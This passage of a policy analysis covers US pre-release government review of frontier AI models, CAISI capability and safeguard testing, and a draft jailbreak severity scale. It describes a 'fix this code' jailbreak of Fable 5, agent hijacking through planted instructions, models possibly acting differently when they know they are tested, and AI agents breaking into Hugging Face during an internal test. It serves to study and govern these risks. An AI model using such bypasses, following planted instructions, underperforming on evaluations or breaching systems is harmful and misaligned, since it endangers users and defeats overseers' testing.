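The order and the reported framework define a covered model differently. Under the order, coverage depends on cyber capability alone, while under the framework it also depends on whether the model is closed and whether it poses national security risks of any kind. None of the accounts explains how the two definitions fit together. One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be enough for a company that talks to officials every week and has just built its best model yet, but a company slightly behind the leaders has to guess whether its next model will count.

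The confidentiality terms are also hard to interpret. Axios reported limits on "employees" without specifying whether they work for the developer or the government. The order attaches its insider-risk and non-disclosure conditions to the government's access, which suggests they are meant mainly to protect developers from leaks by officials. It is unclear how long officials may keep a model, or whether the NSA may use it for its own intelligence work during the review.

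Because the framework leaves out open models, officials lose the chance to test them before publication, when they could still act on the results. The framework reportedly states explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Its drafters may have had little choice about leaving out foreign open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, as quoted in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government can more easily reach American open-weight developers such as Nvidia, and a voluntary review would have been no more binding on them than on OpenAI.

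Little has emerged about the review framework since August. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman volunteered in September that OpenAI had submitted a later model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". The charter of the new Super Intelligence Force calls for a report to Trump within 120 days covering standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. After its 3 December meeting with developers, the White House announced dates for the September accord, but CNA reported none for the review framework.

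### A hypothetical model on the calendar

Suppose an American company has nearly finished training a closed model called Heron and decides to follow the order. The dates below are invented, and the last column shows which steps have a basis in section 3.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company asks whether Heron is covered | Section 3(b)(i) |
| 22 January | Officials answer that it is | Assumed; the order sets no deadline for an answer |
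| 1 February | The government gets access | Section 3(b)(ii) |
| 3 March | The 30 days end and trusted partners get access | Section 3(b)(ii) and (iii) |
| 16 March | The company releases Heron to the public | Assumed; the order sets no length for the partner stage |

The public gets Heron 43 days after the government does. Under the 90-day window in the May draft, partners would have waited until 2 May and the public until 15 May. Under the 14-day window that some in the industry wanted, partners would have had it on 15 February and the public on 28 February.

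The 30-day limit applies only to the middle of this calendar. Officials would not exceed it if they took two months to decide whether Heron was covered, or if they wanted the partner stage to last until summer. The company could also ignore the whole process and release Heron in January without breaking the order, but it would risk a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

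OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the framework existed. The company spent about a month briefing officials on the models, and Altman held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here*. On 24 June he told staff that OpenAI would begin with a limited preview. The Information reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked for the staggered release, according to Tom's Hardware.

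The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. The limit applied to all three models in the series, including Luna, the cheapest. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios reported on 8 July, in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), that officials had then cleared the models for wide release.

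OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but Fortune (2026) noted that he did not describe them, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay made the models safer.

Heron's calendar has the same 13-day partner stage as GPT-5.6's, but the government finishes its 30 days with Heron before any partner gets the model. With GPT-5.6, officials were still testing after partners had started work. No public account shows that the NSA director designated GPT-5.6 as covered. The date the government first got access to the model is also unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether officials had it for more than 30 days.

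### Who approved the 20 customers

The available evidence shows that Commerce Secretary Lutnick was involved in the release of GPT-5.6, but not that he approved the 20 customers himself. He spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware cites sources who said that Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model to the public without approval.

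The number has better support. The Stack attributes it to Bloomberg, and Republic World also reports roughly 20 companies, each individually approved by the government. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but they could not give details of how the White House approved the names. It is not known whether a single official made the final decision.

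On the day the preview began, Lutnick approved a list of organisations for another company, Anthropic. The list was the annex to his letter about Mythos 5. OpenAI was answering an informal request, so there may be no comparable signed document.

### Planning around a secret threshold

Classifying the test tasks makes sense because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted in Mitchell's report that classifying the benchmark might be justified, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

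The secrecy also makes it harder for developers to plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A company has to rent computing capacity and make commitments to customers months before a launch. It can ask officials for an early answer under section 3(b)(i), but officials have reportedly encouraged companies to bring models that are almost ready for release, when a delay is most disruptive.

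A developer's own danger scale may not predict the government's decision either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, did not cross the "Critical" cyber threshold in its internal safety policy. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own. Officials intervened anyway because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' source.

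Officials could reduce this uncertainty without revealing the test tasks. For example, they could publish a general description of the threshold, such as the ability to break into a fully updated browser without human help, and keep the specific flaws used in the test secret. A developer could then run its own version of the test several months before launch.

### Capability or computing power

Lawmakers could also define covered models by the amount of computation used to train them. The Biden administration used a compute threshold in its withdrawn export control on model weights. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so it could plan its launch accordingly. Outsiders can estimate it too, which would make it harder for a company to stay silent about a large model.

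However, training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created with OpenAI and other developers. All three models did much better when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so a user can make the same trained model better at hacking by increasing its reasoning time. A threshold based on training compute would miss this change, and it could also miss a small, efficiently trained model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

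A capability test more directly measures the danger officials care about, but its results depend on the test conditions. The NSA must decide how long a model may reason, which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets. A model might fall below the threshold in a short test and exceed it in a long one. OpenAI acknowledged a related limit when it wrote that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

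Using both measures would address some of these problems. Developers could use a public compute threshold to determine which models to submit, and the government could then use the classified test to decide which of those are covered. Officials would still need another way to find small but dangerous models. The order includes no initial step for identifying which models to test, so the government depends on developers to come forward or on its own knowledge of what they are building.

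### Biology, chemistry and internal use

The order's cyber threshold would not cover a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The reported framework's phrase "national security risks" could include such a model, but officials haven't published a test for it. Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News.

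The September accord does mention biological and chemical threats, and its signatories are expected to monitor their models in both areas during training and deployment, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But the companies do this monitoring themselves, and the accord does not provide for the 30-day government access in section 3. CAISI's separate testing agreements give officials another way to examine these risks.

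The order also barely addresses what a developer does with a model before release. A company may run a new model on its own systems for months, perhaps to write code or test other models, before it plans any release to partners. The government's 30 days are tied to that planned release, so they may come after much of the internal use. The preference for nearly finished models makes this more likely. Models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

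The reported limits on employees' access would help only during the review, and officials and the public would not learn about earlier accidents from them. The Super Intelligence Force's charter reportedly proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. For now, a company in the voluntary process could submit a model for review without publicly reporting what went wrong during its development.

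### The government's role in choosing customers

OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6 but objected to the government's role in deciding who could use it. It wrote that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer networks. Altman's later praise for the review of Astra is compatible with that complaint, since a company can welcome government testing and still want to choose its own customers.

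There is a case for letting officials help choose who gets a model first. The government may know which water utilities have weak defences, or which applicants have links to a foreign intelligence service. A developer choosing alone has a commercial reason to favour its largest customers. In section 2 of the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many of these organisations are unlikely to be among a developer's 20 most valuable partners.

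Early access is worth money. If a bank receives a powerful model a month before its rivals, it can repair its software sooner and start learning how to build products with the model. Ropes & Gray says the process might create a tier of companies with preferential access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that officials may ask applicants for sensitive information and continuing cooperation in return for access. Demand was strong by the summer, but nobody outside the administration seemed to understand the programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

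The government's influence may also extend beyond new releases. CNBC reported in July, citing two unnamed people, that the administration would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, another programme that gives selected organisations a model for cyber defence. The approvals would run through Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats that account and includes a White House official's response that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary.

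Both statements could be accurate if officials approve the partners and the company decides on the release. The distinction would matter little to a bank waiting for access. If officials published a short list of eligibility criteria and gave written reasons for each refusal, they could still keep out risky applicants, and favouritism would be easier to detect.

Foreign organisations face even more uncertainty. OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week of the GPT-5.6 preview. Around the same time, officials and companies were negotiating who should get new models in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). A month later, people briefed on the finished framework still could not tell Axios whether an allied government would qualify.

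## Government testing before release

Officials need test results to decide sensibly whether a model requires special handling or who should get it first. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, almost two years before Trump's order created the 30-day review. CAISI examines what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. These require different tests, often on different versions of the same model.

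### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign memoranda with NIST, in 2024. Under these agreements, NIST planned to work with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, to suggest ways both companies could make their models safer. NIST and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had already renegotiated the two older agreements. The developers give CAISI models before release, and CAISI may keep testing them afterwards. In return, the companies get a main point of contact in the government and information they can use to improve their products.

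The 2024 announcement was about safety research. In the 2026 announcement, NIST emphasised national security and listed "the state of international AI competition" among the things the government wanted to understand. Neither announcement sets a minimum period of access, defines which models a company must submit, or gives CAISI a deadline for reporting its results.

White House officials later told CAISI to take down the May announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Two people familiar with CAISI's work confirmed to the news site Transformer that the testing itself continued, as reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

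### What happens to the model

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none. Suppose evaluators give an ordinary version 100 hacking tasks, and it refuses 60 and solves 30 of the other 40. Its score of 30 per cent reflects both its skill and its refusals. If the same model would solve 70 tasks with its refusals removed, 70 per cent is the better estimate of what a thief could do with the weights or a customer could do with a very good jailbreak.

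The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Some test questions, such as those that draw on nuclear weapons design or the government's own methods of attack, are too sensitive to show a company. The developer also has good reason not to share the model's weights. NIST's announcement does not specify whose computers the model runs on during a classified test. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

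CAISI's staff are mainly specialists in AI and measurement, so they need help with weapons and infrastructure. Much of it comes through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that the centre chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024 with these founding members:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
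- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. Members develop tests together, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. This work covers areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Evaluators from these agencies can take part in CAISI's tests of a company's model, so if a developer signs with CAISI, several agencies may examine its model.

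### Testing what a model can do

CAISI has published a detailed account of its April 2026 capability tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The account shows how CAISI tests models, although DeepSeek had released this one before the tests.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the evaluators ran the model on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. They first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. They then tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They had committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance, so they could not choose benchmarks to make a model look good or bad.

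For tasks with many steps, the model ran inside a standard agent program that let it use tools. CAISI capped the number of tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. The cap was one million weighted tokens for the hacking tasks and PortBench, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 32% |
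| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language; unpublished tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Overall ability score, all nine benchmarks | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

The overall score comes from a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

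pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the grid of results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, then scaled the scores so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving any task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

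By this measure, V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked as good as models only two months old. The choice of benchmarks appears to matter, since the table shows GPT-5.5 leading V4 Pro by 34 percentage points on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI has kept private, but by only 6 on the public science questions. The gap may be smaller on the public test because models saw those questions or similar ones during training, or because the test has become too easy to separate good models from better ones. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

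A capability score is closer to a minimum than a full measure of what a model can do. NIST acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. An attacker with more money and better tools could get better results from the same model. The average score can also obscure a dangerous level of hacking ability, because hacking counts for only a fifth of it. The hacking benchmark consists of puzzles with known solutions, so officials can't tell from a score of 71 per cent whether a model could break into a utility whose staff are watching for intruders.

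Evaluators are still working out common rules for tests like these. CAISI wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until the end of March.

### Testing whether the safeguards hold

A safeguard test should use the product customers will get, with its refusals and classifiers switched on. Testers send requests that the system should block, first plainly and then with jailbreaks. They count how often they get a usable answer, or measure how long it takes to get one.

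CAISI reported results of this kind in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

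In hijacking, unlike in jailbreaking, the user is the victim. A company putting an agent in its finance department would care about the hijacking result even if it trusted all its employees. The jailbreak figure matters less for an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, because users can train away the model's refusals.

Safeguards that hold up in testing before release can still be bypassed later. According to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026), none of the government and private testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch found a universal jailbreak, but Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower way around them. Testers who fail to find a jailbreak have learned that it is hard to find with their skills and time, but someone else may try a different idea.

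A successful jailbreak is also hard to interpret without a capability test. Anthropic argued that Amazon's jailbreak was minor because all eight other models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so some bypasses would reveal nothing dangerous. CAISI could independently test whether other models can do the same things before officials react to a jailbreak.

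The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran a different safeguard test on products already on sale. In spring 2026 its investigators secretly tried to plan attacks with Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, using two of the systems for a mass-casualty plot with explosives and two for an attack on the electrical grid. All four systems refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got usable help from each in under 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to draw statistical conclusions or compare companies.

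OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. Evaluators call a model's contribution "uplift", meaning how much better a person does with the model than without it. They usually measure it by giving two similar groups the same task and letting only one use the model. A model might answer every forbidden question and still provide little uplift if a search engine gives the same answers. It might also provide a lot of uplift to beginners and almost none to experts. On 24 November CAISI published a draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February.

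### Flaws found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products

CAISI's work with the two companies in 2025 was closer to ordinary security testing. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. By combining them with an agent-hijacking attack, CAISI could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

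Anthropic gave a similar account the same month. Government testers had tried successive versions of its classifiers, and one universal jailbreak they found led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of patching just that weakness. Both accounts come from the companies, which choose what to publish, but they describe specific flaws and repairs, which is better evidence that testing helps than praise from the companies or the government.

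### Where the findings go

CAISI gives its findings directly to the developer, which decides what to change. NIST describes the results as "driving voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can recommend changes but not order them. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials the new safeguards it builds in response to jailbreaks, so that they can test whether the safeguards work.

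Other agencies learn of the results by taking part in the tests or through TRAINS. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. NIST says that under this agreement, CAISI will support evaluations when agencies buy AI through a federal platform called USAi. A company could therefore lose a government customer because of a weak result, even though CAISI cannot penalise the company.

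When a model under test finds a flaw in another company's software, such as a web browser, that company has to fix it because the model's developer can't. The Treasury's clearinghouse, which Trump created in section 2(d) of his June order, handles these flaws. Amazon's report on Fable contained both kinds of problem, describing a way around the model's safeguards and software vulnerabilities that the model then identified. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse, but its promise doesn't specify whether software flaws that government testers find during a confidential pre-release test must also go there.

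That gap could matter because the NSA belongs to TRAINS and could use unrepaired flaws to break into foreign networks. Clear reporting rules would reassure software makers that testers tell them about the flaws they find.

### How much the public can read

NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. At least four reports are public: the two DeepSeek evaluations and two joint reports with Britain's institute from late 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The exact share of evaluations with public reports is hard to calculate because NIST has not explained what it counts as one evaluation, and a single report can include results from several models. The 2025 DeepSeek report compared seven models, and a chart in the V4 Pro report used results from 35.

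The published reports give some idea of whether politics affects CAISI's results. Lutnick introduced the 2025 evaluation by claiming that "American AI dominates", and CAISI reported that a comparable American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best. Seven months later, it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. At least until June, CAISI was evidently able to publish a result awkward for American companies.

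That month officials including National Cyber Director Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times. In August Congress began asking about the halt. The reports had not resumed by 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CAISI has continued to publish guidance, including the October practices for handling agents that escape their limits and the November draft on uplift. Outsiders can therefore see how CAISI thinks companies should test models, but not how the newest models performed in its own tests.

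Readers cannot tell from developers' system cards, the technical documents released with new models, whether CAISI found nothing or found something serious that the company fixed and never mentioned. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by Britain's AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that the British institute was better at the work, but CAISI's findings may have been confidential.

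### Time, staff and money

A short test can produce a capability score, since evaluators can run many benchmark tasks at once. Searching for jailbreaks takes longer because testers have to invent new attacks and adapt the ones that fail. A developer may also retrain a classifier after the tests, in which case the public gets a slightly different system from the one CAISI examined.

CAISI is small for this amount of work. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It calculates that the British institute has almost six times as much funding, and reports that it has more than three times as many staff. Both outlets' figures imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.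 But CAISI has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, according to Transformer, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

Even with more staff, evaluators could get misleading results, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with a real customer. Benchmark tasks often look artificial. Evaluators would underestimate the model's hacking skill if it held back on those tasks, and overestimate its safeguards if it refused more readily than usual. They can look for warning signs by reading the model's intermediate reasoning, or by training it further on the test tasks and watching for a sudden jump in its score. CAISI's V4 Pro report describes no such check.

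### No power to compel or block

CAISI cannot demand a model or block its release, and Congress has not given the centre a permanent legal basis, as Tom's Hardware noted in May. A company that dislikes the terms of its agreement can leave, although after the June export order it might worry about how officials would respond. OpenAI wants the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. The company has a practical interest in this, because a civilian office with technical staff it knows may be easier to work with than the security agencies that gained influence in June.

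CAISI's independence from the White House is also in question. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone altered a result, because the assessments are unpublished.

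The Fable dispute is the clearest evidence of how much influence CAISI's tests have. The centre appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and officials reportedly briefed the centre's director, Chris Fall, on the model's technical capabilities. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on what followed. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

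## Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

In June, officials treated a way Amazon had found around Fable 5's safeguards as a national security threat, while Anthropic called it minor. They had no agreed scale for comparing those judgements. When Fable returned at the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The draft would probably give Amazon's finding the lowest score. But that score depends almost entirely on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, and most of the published evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

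### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's report is unpublished, and the fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable refused when the researchers asked it to look for security problems in some code but complied when they asked it to repair the code. A model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn from the repairs where the flaws were.

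The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, according to Moussouris (quoted in Willison, 2026). They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). She argued that defenders need exactly this kind of help. She also signed the open letter against the export controls. The letter argued that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could review code in a similar way.

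Officials had heard from at least five companies besides Amazon. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This suggests that officials found any gap in the safeguards alarming because of how powerful the model behind them was. Anthropic and Moussouris looked instead at what the model had produced when its safeguards were bypassed.

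### Anthropic's tests on weaker models

In Anthropic's tests, less capable models reproduced the demonstration of an attack, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws that Fable had found. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos.

These are the company's own results, although the open letter's signatories made a similar claim about other models. The tests are evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could have extracted from Fable with harder material. The models may have seen the publicly known flaws in their training data, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than the subtle ones Mythos is known for finding.

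A more informative test would use the technique on software with subtle, undiscovered flaws and compare Fable's results with those of weaker models. If Fable found many that the others missed, officials would have had good reason to worry even though the original examples were harmless. Anthropic's account of its tests covers only the examples in Amazon's report.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

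Fable's classifiers are meant to distinguish four kinds of cybersecurity request. Anthropic wants them to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes developing exploits and breaking into systems. Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day, but the classifiers cannot detect whether a user has permission. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign use includes debugging and fixing flaws that someone has already identified.

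Anthropic blocks some low-risk and benign requests as a precaution and calls them the safety margin. Suppose a classifier rates each request from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests start at 80. If it blocks only requests rated 80 or more, it could let a dangerous one through by rating it slightly too low. If it blocks everything rated 50 or more, the requests between 50 and 80 form the safety margin.

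Now suppose a jailbreak makes any request look 15 points safer. A request that deserves a 60 gets a 45 and passes, so the user has bypassed the safeguards. But the answer is probably harmless, and a dangerous request that deserves an 85 still gets a 70 and fails. These invented numbers show how a jailbreak can enter the margin without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic puts every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June in this minor category, which is distinct from universal jailbreaks and from narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour.

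Anthropic's list of request types only partly supports its description of Amazon's finding as routine defensive work. The list classifies repairing known flaws as benign but exploit development as high-risk, and the one demonstration of an attack appears to count as exploit development. The demonstration could therefore be output that Fable should block, even if it gives attackers nothing they can't get from other models.

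Anthropic claims that its new classifier blocks over 99 per cent of attempts, but this figure covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report, not variations on it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested and praised the safeguards.

Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic appears to have blocked the technique, but the extra blocking of routine coding requests is the kind of drawback she described. Users had already complained at Fable's first release that it was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Resilient Cyber's writer triggered the classifier while using Fable to look for research on jailbreaks. In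 July Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that obstruct defenders while leaving the underlying software flaws in place.

### The four criteria and the levels

Under the draft scale, a scorer rates a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the points. Two of the criteria, capability gain and breadth, measure what an attacker gets from the jailbreak. The other two, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, measure how soon it could cause harm.

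| Criterion | What the scorer judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models already offer the same help | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
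| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is public or very easy to find |

The total determines one of five levels:

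- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, though Anthropic does not give an exact multiple. If the multiple were five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, it is CJS-0 and the other three criteria don't count. This rule prevents a useless trick from reaching a high total just because it is famous and easy to repeat.

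Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which scorers may raise. They might do so if the model has revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick remedy, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

In its June post, Anthropic described a response only for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. The company did not commit to withdrawing a model at any severity level, so the scale would have settled only part of the June dispute. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials had given the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

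### Scoring the Amazon finding

If Anthropic's tests are a fair measure, the capability gain is zero, so the finding is CJS-0 and the scorer can stop there. A scorer who thought the technique would reveal much more on harder software might give the capability gain at least one point and go on to the other criteria.

The breadth score would then be above zero, because the technique worked on several flaws, but it should be fairly low. The technique unlocked one kind of task, finding weaknesses in code that the user supplies. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it also helped with writing ransomware or moving through a victim's network.

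Ease of weaponisation is harder to judge. The request was simple enough for a beginner to make, which points to a high score. But the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts, and those scripts tested repairs. Anthropic defines this criterion as the effort needed to reach a working attack, but also says it refers to skill with language models, not hacking skill. A scorer who focused on the prompt would give a higher score than one who focused on the work afterwards.

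The draft's definition of discoverability could also support either a low or a high score. Amazon initially reported the technique in confidence, which would justify a zero if the scorer treated Amazon as a trusted finder. But the draft gives the maximum score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and asking a coding model to repair code is an obvious thing to try. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, so it should not affect the score much. The press had published the method by 15 June, so the score would have been high from then on.

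Moussouris claimed that nobody could fix the weakness and offered this as a reason to leave Fable alone, but the lack of a quick remedy is one of Anthropic's reasons to raise a jailbreak's level on this scale. The two positions are compatible only if the technique offers attackers nothing new.

### An invented severe case

Suppose a short prompt posted on a public forum switches off most of Fable's cyber safeguards on the first try. With it, experienced hackers can find and exploit new flaws in days instead of months, and no other available model gives them the same help. The prompt also works for building malware and hiding an intrusion.

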